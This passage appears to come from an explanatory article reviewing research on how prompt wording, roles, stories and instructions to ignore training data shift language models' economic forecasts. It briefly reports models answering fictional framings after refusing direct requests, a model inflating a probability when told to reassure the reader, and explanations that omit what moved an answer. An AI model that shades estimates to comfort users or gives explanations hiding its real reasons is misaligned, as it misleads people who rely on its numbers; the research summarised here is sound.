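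A control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%, and the other 37 prompts added to or changed that request. Some left the task almost unchanged, for instance by repeating the question or saying that the forecast was important for the user's career. Others prescribed a method, such as starting from the historical frequency of similar events or arguing both sides. The researchers compared each prompt's Brier score with the control's on the same question and model.

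| Prompt | Mean forecast | Change in Brier score against control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.3% | – |
| "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" | 42.7% | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | 42.8% | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | 43.5% | −0.011 |
| Say that the forecast matters for the user's career | 46.1% | +0.004 |
| Update a prior by Bayes' rule | 47.6% | +0.030 |
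| Propose five answers, evaluate them and select one | 47.0% | +0.033 |

(Negative changes are improvements. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227.)

In the main analysis, only the two lowest-ranked prompts differed reliably from the control, and both made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis also found small benefits from the frequency question, the base-rate prompt and a prompt to identify a general principle first. But it treats the forecasts as independent, even though each question appears up to four times, once per model. The main analysis accounts for this repetition, so its finding that no prompt clearly helped deserves more weight.

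An instruction to use Bayes' rule made forecasts worse, even though the rule is correct. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without doing the reasoning. The prompt also pushed forecasts further from 50%, to an average distance of 19.9 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the control. This cannot be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning and the propose-and-select prompt produced forecasts almost equally far from 50% (17.2 and 17.5 points), but one did slightly better than the control and the other did clearly worse.

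Any benefit from the two base-rate prompts may have come simply from lowering the forecasts, and this is hard to rule out. Both prompts lowered the average forecast, and if most of the questions resolved as no, any prompt that did so would tend to improve the score. A base rate is more obviously useful for forecasting a collapse, but the model still has to choose which kind of event to count.

The second study added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions. Some combined the promising prompts from the first study, and others came from earlier forecasting research or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools. None reliably improved accuracy, and one, written by expert forecasters, made it worse by 0.023. That prompt asks for betting odds, then for related events that would change the odds, and then for a final number.

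### How stable accuracy can hide large shifts

Wording seems to have little effect on average accuracy, but it can change individual forecasts and even their average level. In the second study, the mean forecast for the same 100 questions was 38.4% with a prompt that combined base rates and frequencies, and 50% with the expert forecasters' prompt.

For example, suppose a model states a 40% probability for each of two events, and a new prompt raises both forecasts to 60%. Exactly one of the events then occurs.

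- At 40%, the squared errors are 0.36 for the event that occurred and 0.16 for the one that did not, so the mean Brier score is 0.26.
- At 60%, they are 0.16 and 0.36, and the mean is again 0.26.

Both forecasts rose by 20 points, but the average score did not change because one forecast improved by as much as the other got worse. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average forecast, so neither average is a reliable measure of how much a prompt changes the answer to one question.

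The study's own figures allow a rough estimate of the hidden movement. If a forecast changes from p₁ to p₂ and the outcome is o, its squared error changes by

(p₂ − p₁)(p₁ + p₂ − 2o)

One prompt printed the question twice, adding no new information. Compared with the control, it changed the Brier score by an average of only −0.009, but the standard deviation of the change across forecasts was 0.092. A ten-point shift centered on 50%, such as from 45% to 55%, changes a forecast's Brier score by 0.10, up or down depending on the outcome. Most forecasts were not far from 50%, so the standard deviation corresponds to a typical shift of very roughly ten percentage points.

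Some of that movement was probably noise, because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting the researchers used. Each model answered each prompt only once per question, so we can't tell how much of the ten points the repetition caused.

Average accuracy is even less informative about rare events. In a set of 100 questions, raising a forecast of collapse from 2% to 10% would worsen the average Brier score by only 0.0001 if no collapse happened, which is too small to notice. Yet an investor who would ignore a 2% risk might change plans at 10%.

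### Gains, losses and advice

The experiments that best isolate the effect of wording tend to measure what models choose or recommend, not the probabilities they state. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), models took part in an imaginary vote. Anyone who chose option A would survive, while anyone who chose B would die unless B got enough votes. One wording stressed the individual's own survival, and the other pointed out that everyone would survive if most people chose B. Claude models chose B in about 7% of answers with the first wording and 97% with the second. For Grok models, the share rose from 35% to 53%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

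The shifts are striking, but they may not be mistakes. The second wording implies that people who choose A survive if A wins, but never states it. More importantly, the best choice depends on what others will do. If everyone reads a description that makes B sound like the cooperative option, it is reasonable to expect more votes for B. Each model also answered each wording only five times.

For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, a user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version mentions a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version mentions a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one. Each scenario also had a neutral version and was written with four different probabilities of success.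 Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered yes, no or uncertain and rated the risk of the action and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version. The recommendation switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases. GPT-4o mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63% of cases, and Qwen3-VL-235B least often, in 22%.

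The effect on the ratings depended on the probability of success:

| Probability of success | Change in risk rating, loss minus gain | Change in confidence rating, loss minus gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.54 | +0.79 |
| 40% | +0.29 | +0.56 |
| 60% | +0.21 | +0.19 |
| 80% | +0.11 | −0.14 |

The loss version made an action look riskier at every level, but the difference was about five times as large at 20% as at 80%. Three people who rated a sample of the answers without knowing which version had produced them also thought the loss answers presented more risk.

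To check that the effect didn't depend on stiff templates, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave them to three of the models, three times per version. The recommendation changed in 34.2% of matched pairs, compared with 36.8% for the original templates. Repeating the same conversational prompt changed it in only 7.1% of comparisons, so chance is a poor explanation for most of the effect. The forecasting study did not include a comparison with repeated prompts.

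However, the benchmark measures the advice a model gives when the prompt supplies the probability, whereas a model asked about a collapse has to produce the probability itself. A model could state a 3% chance of collapse however the question is worded and still advise more caution when the user mentions the 3% chance of collapse instead of the 97% chance of avoiding one. If the pattern in the table continued beyond 80%, the difference in perceived risk would be small at 97%, but the researchers did not test probabilities that high.

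They also tried two remedies on the conversational prompts. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and disregard the phrasing reduced changes in the recommendation from 34.2% to 22.8%. Writing both probabilities into the prompt, which made the gain and loss versions identical, worked much better. It reduced changes to 6.7%, about the same as when a prompt is repeated unchanged.

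## Experiments that give the model a role, a story or a theory

Telling a model to answer as the chief risk officer of a bank changes the kind of document the model is continuing. The training data include speeches by central bankers, investment newsletters, lecture notes and novels about the end of civilisation, which differ in how they use numbers. Naming a speaker in the prompt makes the words such speakers usually use more probable.

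Central bankers seldom predict a collapse in public, partly because the prediction could start a bank run. A model that has learned this pattern would give a low probability when writing a central banker's speech, whether the true risk was 1% or 10%. That number could accurately reflect what a central banker would say and still be useless as an estimate of the risk.

A role such as "chief risk officer" might also help by leading the model to consider bank capital and short-term debt, which its training data covered but it would otherwise have left out. Nobody can tell from a single answer whether the role improved the reasoning or only changed the character the model was playing. Researchers have therefore mostly tested roles on quantities with known outcomes, such as inflation and job postings.

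### A speech by the chair of the Federal Reserve

*ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) reports the best-known of these experiments, run in mid-2023 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models, now outdated, had a training cutoff of September 2021, so the researchers could ask about the following year and check the answers. Two research assistants with separate accounts each sent every prompt to each model 50 times, which gave 100 answers per prompt and model.

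Both models refused every direct request for inflation and unemployment rates, but they complied when the prompt asked for fiction. In one scene, an unnamed economist lectures undergraduates on the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, and reads out both rates month by month. In another, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, reads them out in a speech set in October 2022.

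The choice of speaker made a large difference. With the economist, the range of GPT-4's answers included the actual inflation rate in only four months. With Powell, the answers came closer to actual inflation, and in every month their range included the figure from a University of Michigan survey of what consumers expected. But a wide range is more likely to include the right figure, and the Powell range for October 2021, one month after the cutoff, ran from 2.5% at the 5th percentile to 6.25% at the 95th. In eight months the actual rate was an outlier among the answers. The Powell answers were better on unemployment, where their range was narrow, followed the real decline and always included the true rate.

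The person who reads out a statistic has no effect on the statistic, so the gap between the two speakers is unwarranted sensitivity. (One could argue that a Fed chair's speech about inflation hints that inflation has become a problem, but Fed chairs give speeches about inflation in good years too.)

A third scene added to Powell's speech the news that Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and that the United States and Europe were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas. The prompt was wrong about gas, which the European Union did not embargo that year. But the invasion was real, relevant and later than the training cutoff, so news of it should have improved the forecasts. An energy embargo should also raise inflation forecasts, if it changes them at all, but GPT-4's median inflation forecasts fell and became less accurate. Its unemployment forecasts got worse as well. GPT-3.5's inflation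 forecasts became more spread out, but their median jumped in March 2022, right after the invasion, which makes economic sense.

Pham and Cunningham conclude that stories greatly improve ChatGPT's forecasts. Their data can't show this for the economy, because ChatGPT refused to answer without a story, leaving no forecasts to compare with the ones it gave in stories.

Their test on the 2022 Academy Awards is fairer but has a milder form of the same problem. GPT-4 picked Will Smith as best actor in 19% of answers when asked directly, and in 97% when it wrote a scene about a family watching the ceremony. However, about three-quarters of the direct answers named several actors or none. When GPT-4 named just one, it chose Smith 73% of the time, so much of the improvement came from getting the model to give a single name. That doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the best actress winner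 received 22% of the single picks with the direct prompt but won in 42% of the stories.

The 97% is the share of stories in which Smith won, so it isn't a stated probability either. A sensible forecaster could have made him the favourite without being nearly that sure. The same method would be worse for forecasting a collapse. If someone asked for a hundred scenes set in the American economy of 2031, the share that contained a collapse would depend partly on how much writers like to write about collapses.

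### Stories on models that answer directly

Later models mostly answer forecasting questions when asked, so a story loses its main advantage and can be properly compared with a direct question. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the models' training cutoffs. The direct prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster and asked for a probability. The story prompt asked for a script in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome on the day the question resolves. Both prompts included the same news articles.

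The direct prompt was usually more accurate. These are Brier scores for some of the models, using the median of five answers to each question:

| Model | Direct prompt | Story prompt |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 | 0.198 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

For o3, the difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B are too small to mean much. Of these six models, the one that forecast best when asked directly lost the most accuracy, perhaps because its accuracy had the most room to fall.

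Lu had to insist in the story prompt that the two experts are never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote a scene in which the experts sigh over a failed prediction, which is no use as a forecast. The instruction may itself have hurt accuracy, since characters who are never wrong have little reason to say 60%, and misplaced certainty worsens a Brier score. The comparison therefore covers only this kind of story and doesn't rule out that a better one would do less harm.

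These results give no reason to put a collapse question inside a story when the model will answer it directly. They can't show whether a story would raise or lower the stated probability, because Brier scores measure accuracy and most of the questions were about much more ordinary events.

### Two thousand economists with one opinion

Giving a model a role without a story can have little effect. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 2,368 economic experts and had it answer the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters as each of them. They repeated this for 50 quarterly rounds between 2013 and 2025 and compared the results with 100 answers per round that had no persona. The personas did not measurably improve accuracy.

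The personas' forecasts also barely differed from one another. For inflation in the following year, the typical standard deviation across personas was 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 among the human forecasters. In a typical round, at least half of the personas gave exactly the same figure. Averaging two thousand such forecasts therefore adds little information to a single one.

A role could still change a forecast of collapse. Iadisernia and Camassa kept only personas that another model had rated as neutral, focused on Europe and knowledgeable about monetary policy. They rejected, for example, a technologist who sees central banks as a major obstacle to growth. This filter removed many of the personas most likely to give an unusual forecast. Every prompt also contained the central bank's latest press release and current economic figures, which left the personas little room to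 differ. Someone who asks about a collapse usually supplies no figures and may choose a role with strong opinions.

Other work suggests that such roles do matter. Iadisernia and Camassa cite a study by Zarifhonarvar in which personas with political leanings produced partisan differences in expected inflation, similar to those in surveys of people. They also cite Hansen and colleagues, who wrote personas by hand from the education and jobs of real American forecasters and found that accuracy fell when they removed the personas. The two results on accuracy conflict, perhaps because Hansen's personas matched the people whose survey the model was imitating, but the studies also differ in country and prompt. Schoenegger and colleagues found almost no change in accuracy from a short prompt that cast the model as a superforecaster.

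In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) found larger differences between roles. They gave GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models past figures on employment, including an index of online job postings in 55 sectors, and asked them to forecast future values in seven roles. For yearly postings in 2024 and 2025, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 31 index points for the human resources manager and 40 for the AI specialist. The economics researcher had the fourth-lowest error. On the other three datasets, a "principal analyst" told to combine several kinds of evidence had the lowest average error.

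But the prompts for these roles give forecasting advice as well as job titles. The human resources manager's prompt includes an instruction to cap implausible yearly spikes, and the economics researcher's includes one to "dampen extremes and smooth trajectories." Following such advice will change a forecaster's predictions, whatever the job title. Osborn and colleagues attribute their result to how the persona frames the problem, but their design can't separate the effect of the title from that of the advice. The comparison by role also doesn't include a prompt with no role.

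For quarterly postings, averaging the last three values gave a typical error of 23 points, compared with 37 for the best role, so the choice of role was not the most important decision. This should discourage people from picking a role for a collapse question because it sounds expert, although a moving average is no help with an event that hasn't happened yet.

### An audience that needs reassuring

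The prompt can also describe the person who will read the answer. In one small, informal test, GPT-4o gave the probability that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, would be solved before 2040. The prompt described the reader as either a researcher or a policy-maker, and half of the versions added that the model was trying to reassure this person. Each of the four versions ran eight times, in separate conversations.

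The request for reassurance raised the probability by nearly 30 percentage points for both audiences, while the choice of audience made little difference. When the question was repeated in the same conversation, the probability drifted down in the reassuring versions and up in the others, possibly because the model treats a repeated question as a sign that the user wanted a different answer.

The experiment used only eight runs per version, one old model and one question. Still, the result is easy to believe, because the model was told both to give an estimate and to be comforting. A model that raises the number is arguably following its instructions. But the percentage looks the same as an honest estimate, so a reader who sees only the answer can't tell that the model was also told to be comforting.

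If the effect carries over to economic collapse, it should lower the forecast instead of raising it, since the reassuring answer there is a low one. A 3% forecast can't fall by 30 percentage points, so it is more useful to compare odds. A rise from 40% to 70% multiplies the odds by 3.5, and dividing the odds of a 3% forecast by 3.5 gives a probability of about 0.9%. That would be a small change in percentage points but a cut of more than two-thirds in the stated risk. The user might never know the cause, because the company that runs the service could have put a request for a calm tone in its standing instructions.

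### Four theories and twenty invented nations

A theory, unlike a role, makes claims about the world. A model that reasons from the theory that rising inequality and rivalry among elites bring down states should give a different probability for an unequal country than a model that reasons from, say, trade balances. The difference is a problem only if the user mistakes the theory's forecast for the model's best estimate.

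Sometimes the user wants a theory's own forecast. Marginal Revolution's *Tetlock on Testing Grand Theories with AI* (2024) describes a proposal by Philip Tetlock, the forecasting researcher whom Lu put into a script. He suggests having models reconstruct rival schools of thought in international politics as they stood around 1990 and imitate the forecasts that each would have made. One could then check which school did best. The main worry is whether the model would portray each school faithfully. A modern model's training data may also show which forecasts failed.

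Combining such forecasts into one overall estimate requires deciding how likely each theory is to be right. Suppose a pessimistic theory implies a 20% chance of collapse and the alternatives imply 2%. A person who gives the pessimistic theory a 10% chance of being right should estimate 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%. A prompt that tells the model to reason from the pessimistic theory in effect raises that 10% to 100%.

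The experiment closest to forecasting an economic collapse is *Does the story you hand an AI decide its answer?*, on the website of Ljubisa Bojic, a researcher at the University of Belgrade. Two language models made 600 forecasts about the collapse of 20 invented nations, using either plain reasoning or one of four theories of history. One of the theories shifted the forecasts towards collapse, with seven changing in that direction and none in the other. The nations stayed in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.98.

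Inventing the nations was a good idea because a model can't recall what happened to an imaginary country. This avoids lookahead bias, which spoils most tests on past crises. But imaginary countries have no real outcomes, so no forecast can be right or wrong. The plain forecasts could just as well have been too low, although the summary on the website presents the shift as bias rather than analysis.

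Bojic also does not seem to have published a full account of the study beyond the summary, and the publication list on his website in August 2026 doesn't include it. The summary leaves out the prompts and the size of the shift in percentage points. It also doesn't define a flip, though the most natural reading is a move across 50%. The total of 600 would fit three runs of every combination of 20 nations, two models and five ways of reasoning, but that is a guess from the arithmetic.

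If flips in both directions were equally likely, seven independent flips would all go the same way about one time in 64. This suggests that the tilt is real, but the evidence would be weaker if several of the flips came from repeated runs on the same nation, because those aren't independent. The study's result is interesting but tentative until the details are public.

### Why the ranking can hold while the level moves

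A theory can change the forecasts and leave the ranking of nations almost untouched, as one should expect when the same theory goes into every prompt. It can act like a constant that multiplies every nation's odds, while the descriptions, which differ from case to case, separate the risky nations from the safe ones.

Suppose that a theory triples the odds of collapse for four imaginary nations:

| Nation | Plain reasoning | With the theory |
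|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% |
| B | 10% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 43% |
| D | 40% | 67% |

The order is the same in both columns, and the correlation between them is 0.99. But the average has nearly doubled, from 18% to 35%, and the forecast for nation D has changed from "probably no collapse" to "probably a collapse". The correlation stays high despite this because its formula subtracts each column's average before comparing the columns. If the second column were simply the first with ten points added to every forecast, the correlation would be exactly 1.

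A correlation of 0.98 is therefore almost no evidence that the forecasts are at the right level. It also doesn't guarantee an identical ranking, since two nations with similar forecasts can swap places without lowering the correlation much.

The invented nations have no outcomes that could show which probability is right, and real economies have a related problem. *Candidacy and Trigger* (2026) tests a statistical model of how states collapse. The model's equations for how a country's condition changes from year to year failed to reproduce what happened. But the same measures of a country's condition, combined with data on markets, debt and recent trends, helped to distinguish periods before a collapse from stable ones. The paper concludes that structural weaknesses show which countries are at risk, and that shocks from outside the model determine when a collapse comes.

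The probability that a country's economy will collapse in the next five years depends on its debts and institutions, and also on how often wars, pandemics and financial panics occur. A description of the debts and institutions may be enough to place the country above or below its neighbours in risk, but it doesn't include how often those shocks occur. A theory of history plausibly changes the model's estimate so easily because the rest of the prompt constrains it so little.

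Different models given the same story can also agree on the direction of an effect but disagree on its size. Max Ghenis's *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions* had models write a scene in which a Federal Reserve economist reviews the American economy of 2025, after either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump had won the 2024 election. With 500 trials per model and measure, GDP per head was higher in the Harris scenes than in the Trump scenes, by $388 for GPT-4o and $802 for Grok. A model can reasonably give different answers for the two scenes, because they describe different events. The disagreement between the models about the size of the gap is harder to defend, since both had the same figures in the prompt. Their agreement on direction is weak evidence that the direction is right, because models learn from much of the same writing, and Ghenis knew of no past test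 that showed how accurate such forecasts are.

Someone comparing many countries can keep the model's ranking, if it is stable, and multiply all the odds by one number, chosen so that the average probability matches a historical base rate, such as Barro and Ursúa's 3.7% a year for the start of a 10% fall in GDP per head. If they ask about only one country, they get a single percentage and can't tell how much of it is due to the theory unless they also ask the question without it.

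## Experiments that tell the model to ignore its training data

Some users add "ignore your training data" to a question about a coming collapse, presumably to get a fresh judgment. Researchers use a similar instruction when they test models on past events. For example, they tell the model that today is some day in 2008 and that it must not use anything it learned about later events. The two instructions serve different purposes, and almost all the evidence comes from the tests on past events.

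### Hiding an outcome and hiding the evidence

In a backtest, a model "forecasts" events that have already happened, so its training data may include the outcomes. For example, Greek GDP fell by about a quarter in the years after 2008, while Australia had no such slump. Suppose a model is told to answer as if it were early 2009 and give the probability that each country's GDP will fall by 10% within five years. It could answer 95% for Greece and 1% for Australia just because its training data cover what happened in both countries. Those answers would earn an excellent Brier score even if the model could not predict which country's economy will collapse next.

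This distortion is called lookahead bias, and the instruction to ignore later events is meant to remove it. If the instruction worked, the model would give roughly the forecast that a well-read person could have given in early 2009.

Nobody knows yet whether an economy will collapse in the next ten years, so the training data contain no outcome to hide. They contain evidence, including base rates and published predictions, and a model that followed the instruction would lose all of it. The model can't follow the instruction completely, because it also learned English and the meaning of "economy" in training. But if it could set aside only its economic knowledge, it would have no reason to prefer 17%, the five-year base rate for a 10% fall in Barro and Ursúa's data, to 1% or 50%.

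Telling a model to ignore its training data can still make sense. Kauk's results suggest that models may repeat an average of published opinion, and a user might want an estimate that doesn't. Or the user might want to know what follows from the figures in the prompt alone. Either aim could justify a different number, but only if the model can ignore what it learned in training.

Backtests can reveal when a model fails to ignore data it was told to ignore. The outcome of a past event is known, so a leak shows up as an answer that is too accurate or that shifts with the date. If later data still influence the answer after an instruction to ignore everything since 2010, it is reasonable to expect that base rates and published opinions still influence it after an instruction to "ignore your training data". Researchers can't check this as directly for a question about the future, because there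 is no known outcome that could leak into the answer.

Backtests can't show whether telling a model to ignore its training data improves its forecasts of the future. In a backtest, a model that disregards the instruction gets an unfairly good score because it can use what it learned about the outcome. When the question is about a future collapse, disregarding the instruction lets the model keep using base rates from its training data, which probably helps. A model that fails these backtests could therefore forecast a collapse better than one that passes.

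### GPT-4o and the year 2010

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, could ignore part of that data when told to. They told it to ignore any information after 2010 and to forecast whether quarterly growth in American GDP would be above 2.5%, a threshold that splits the historical record about in half. The model was right for 97.6% of quarters before the 2010 cutoff and 98.0% of quarters after it. If the instruction had worked, accuracy should have dropped sharply after 2010.

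For quarters after the real training cutoff, accuracy was only 40%, but that figure probably rests on very little data. In the paper's other tests on economic statistics, the post-cutoff period runs from October 2023 to February 2025. That period contains about five quarters of GDP, so 40% may mean two right answers out of five. The result for the years after 2010 is much firmer. Accuracy there would fit one mistake in 51 quarters, and it would be extraordinary for a genuine forecaster to do that well over a period that includes a pandemic.

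In a simpler test that helps explain the result, Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the name of a statistic and a date. For dates before the model's training cutoff, its average error was 0.03 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 0.15 points for GDP growth. For dates after the cutoff, the errors were 0.26 and 0.95 points. For the monthly change in American payrolls, the average error was 0.00% over the last ten years before the cutoff and 97.4% after it. The model could recall the earlier figures so precisely that it didn't have to forecast them.

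Lookahead bias can occur even when the model doesn't recall a specific number. Their example is a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model trained only on text from before the crash might classify the article as optimistic, while one trained on text from after it might classify it as negative. The later model can do this without stating any facts about 2008, because the crash has changed which words it associates with trouble. It isn't obvious how an instruction to leave out later facts would undo this. Judgments about economic risk are especially prone to this bias, since the dangers that seem serious in a description of 2007 are likely to be the ones that later materialised.

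### Errors that point to the future

High accuracy is an ambiguous sign of lookahead bias because a model might simply be good at forecasting. Crane and colleagues, the Federal Reserve researchers who tested the recall of Claude Sonnet 3.5, therefore examined the model's errors. They asked it for the first published figure for GDP growth in a given quarter and told it not to use data from any later quarter. Then they checked whether its errors were related to the gap between actual growth in the next quarter and what professional forecasters had expected.

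Suppose growth was 2% in the spring of some year and unexpectedly jumped to 5% in the summer. If a model's errors in recalling the spring figure are unrelated to the summer figure, they should be as likely to be too low as too high. If the model tends to recall 2.5% in such cases, the summer figure has probably influenced its recall.

Crane and colleagues found some evidence of this. After they controlled for recent growth and the professional forecast, a surprise of one percentage point in the next quarter was associated with a recalled figure about 0.27 points higher for 1960 to 1989, and 0.16 points higher from 1990 on, excluding 2020. There was no clear relationship without those controls or with 2020 included, so they call the evidence preliminary. The test also assumes that the professional forecasters used the available information reasonably well. In their slides on the study, the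 researchers conclude more firmly that the model can't fully follow instructions to ignore its training data.

Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of GDP and then revise it, sometimes for years. When asked for the first estimate, Claude gave figures that behaved like a blend, with an average weight of about two-thirds on the first estimate and one-third on the revised one. This blending would matter most in a crisis. The first estimate for the last quarter of 2008 put the annualised fall in American GDP at 3.8%, and the revised figure is about 8.5%. With those weights, the model would recall a fall of roughly 5.4%, so its "forecast" would start from a worse economy than the one people could see at the time.

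The instruction did have some effect in this study. Crane and colleagues also had the model forecast each quarter from 1995 to 2019 as if it were living in the quarter before. Its errors were always larger than when it could use everything it knew, but only modestly, which is less than one would expect if it had ignored what it knew about the outcome. The forecasts were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters, and often slightly better. GPT-4o lost no accuracy in the 2010 test, but there it only had to say whether growth was above or below 2.5%, so small errors in its memory would seldom have made its answer wrong.

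A model can't reliably apply a cutoff without accurate information about when each fact became public. The researchers told Claude that it was five in the afternoon on a given day and asked for the latest available release of each of 13 economic series. On 20.2% of days over 60 weeks from January 2014, most of Claude's answers for at least one series referred to data that had not yet been released. No single series had this problem on more than 7% of days, but the errors for different series fell on different days. Telling Claude to answer with whatever it was at least 51% sure of made it more accurate about construction spending and less accurate about inflation. Errors of a few days hardly affect a ten-year forecast, but they could invalidate a backtest set in the week Lehman Brothers failed.

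### The same figures in 2005 and 2030

A third way to look for leaks is to change only the date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) uses this idea in two tests. The prompt begins with "IMPORTANT!!!" and forbids the model to use any knowledge of the world after a cutoff date, including historical precedents, except the statistics in the prompt. It then gives today's date, the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and the latest figures for GDP growth and inflation, and asks for a forecast one year ahead. The model has to explain its forecast before it writes the number.

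The first fake date test works like this, with May 2005 as the example:

1. The prompt states that today is May 15, 2005, with an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. The cutoff is three years earlier, May 15, 2002.
2. The model forecasts the interest rate for May 2006, and the researchers collect 100 answers.
3. They change today's date to February 15, 2030, and ask for a forecast for February 2031. The three figures and the 2002 cutoff stay the same.
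4. They collect another 100 answers and compare the two sets.

A model that used only the three figures and what people knew by May 2002 would have no specific information about 2005 or 2030, so its two sets of answers should differ only by sampling noise. If they differ by more than that, the most likely explanation is that the model used something it had learned about the years after 2002.

In the second test, both prompts move the cutoff to May 15, 2005, so the model may use everything up to the supposed day of the forecast. The answers may then legitimately differ, because the model has speeches, news reports and commentary to draw on for 2005 but only the three figures for 2030. A gap between the answers can come from lookahead bias or from context bias, which arises because a model knows more about the background of past dates than it will know about that of future ones. The second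 test can separate the two biases only for a model that has passed the first test.

Context bias would make a backtest of collapse forecasts unreliable even if the model followed its instructions perfectly. A model that answers as if it were November 2008 can draw on an enormous amount of writing about that autumn, but a model judging the economy of 2028 has to do so before anyone has written about it. Models already have less background on the months just before their training cutoff. Crane and colleagues found that, for most of their statistics, Claude's recall errors roughly doubled over the last year of its training data. A search tool can supply some of the missing background, but a model that does well on 2008 may still do much worse on the next crisis.

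Eliseev and Seleznev ran the tests on three open models from 2025, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. They asked for forecasts of the interest rate, inflation and GDP growth at 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. Each model gave 100 answers for each real date and 100 for its 2030 counterpart, for a total of 144,000 forecasts per test. To judge whether two sets of answers differed by more than chance, they measured the largest gap between the two distributions, then shuffled the answers between the sets 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

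All three models failed both tests on all three variables. Each test requires the forecasts to match on every date, with an allowance for making 80 comparisons, so one clear mismatch is enough to fail. There were far more mismatches than that, and the gaps were especially large around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. From 2010 to 2012, the interest-rate forecasts for the real dates stayed close to zero, where the Federal Reserve kept its rate, while the forecasts for 2030 were often higher.

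The year 2009 was an exception. On all four dates that year, the interest-rate forecasts of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 in the second test showed no detectable difference between the real date and 2030. The rate was at zero by then and output was lower than a year earlier, so the figures alone probably supported a forecast of zero whatever the date. A model's stored knowledge seems to matter most when the evidence in the prompt is consistent with several answers. Three statistics, or even thirty, would be consistent with many answers to a question about a collapse within ten years.

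### November 2008

The figures for November 15, 2008, were an interest rate of 1.0%, GDP growth of 0.8% over the past year, and inflation of 3.7%. These also allow different forecasts of the interest rate, because weak growth is a reason to cut it and high inflation is a reason to raise it. In the first test the cutoff was November 2005, well before the crisis. All three models gave lower forecasts of every variable when the prompt was dated 2008 than when it was dated 2030.

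The table shows sample answers that Eliseev and Seleznev printed for this case and for May 2021, when the interest rate was zero, growth was 0.4% and inflation was 4.2%.

| Model | Interest rate a year later, figures dated Nov 2008 | Same figures dated Feb 2030 | GDP growth a year later, figures dated May 2021 | Same figures dated Feb 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 Instruct | 0.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
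| Qwen3 Instruct | 0.5% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | −0.8% |

The Federal Reserve cut its rate to almost zero in December 2008 and left it there for seven years, so the answers dated 2008 were close to the truth and the ones dated 2030 were far off.

Kimi-K2's explanation openly breaks the instruction to ignore training data, citing impaired credit markets and a 40% fall in share prices since 2007. Qwen3's explanation names the collapse of Lehman Brothers as something it is not allowed to consider, then goes back and forth for several paragraphs and ends by lowering the probability slightly.

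DeepSeek's explanation contains nothing forbidden. Growth has slowed sharply, it argues, and a severe contraction is a more pressing danger than inflation, so the rate will fall to near zero. On its own this reads like sound economics. Yet when the same figures carried the date 2030, the same model argued that inflation should come first and that a rate of 1% was far too low. The date was the only thing that had changed, and neither explanation mentions it as a reason. (Explanations often leave out what actually moved an answer, so a clean one is weak evidence that the model followed the instruction.)

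These are single answers, but the researchers also read 20 randomly chosen answers for each model, variable and date. When the prompt gave the real date of November 2008, the models mostly described the figures as the start of a recession.

Most of the facts in the answers that the models had been told not to use dated from between 2005 and 2008, and the banks' troubles were public knowledge by November 2008. In the answers they read from the first test, Eliseev and Seleznev found only a few direct references to events after the forecast date. The case therefore shows that the models disregarded the cutoff, but it is weaker evidence that they used their knowledge of how the crisis ended.

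An answer from the second test is stronger evidence that the model uses data it was told to ignore. Qwen3 had to forecast inflation for July 2009 as if it were August 15, 2008, a few weeks after oil prices had peaked. Its explanation refers to the sharp drop in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009", which nobody could have known about in August 2008. The forecast was still wrong. Qwen3 predicted inflation of 2.1% and called deflation unlikely, but consumer prices fell by about 2% over the twelve months to July 2009. A model can evidently use some later information and still forecast badly, so an inaccurate backtest doesn't prove that the model ignored later data.

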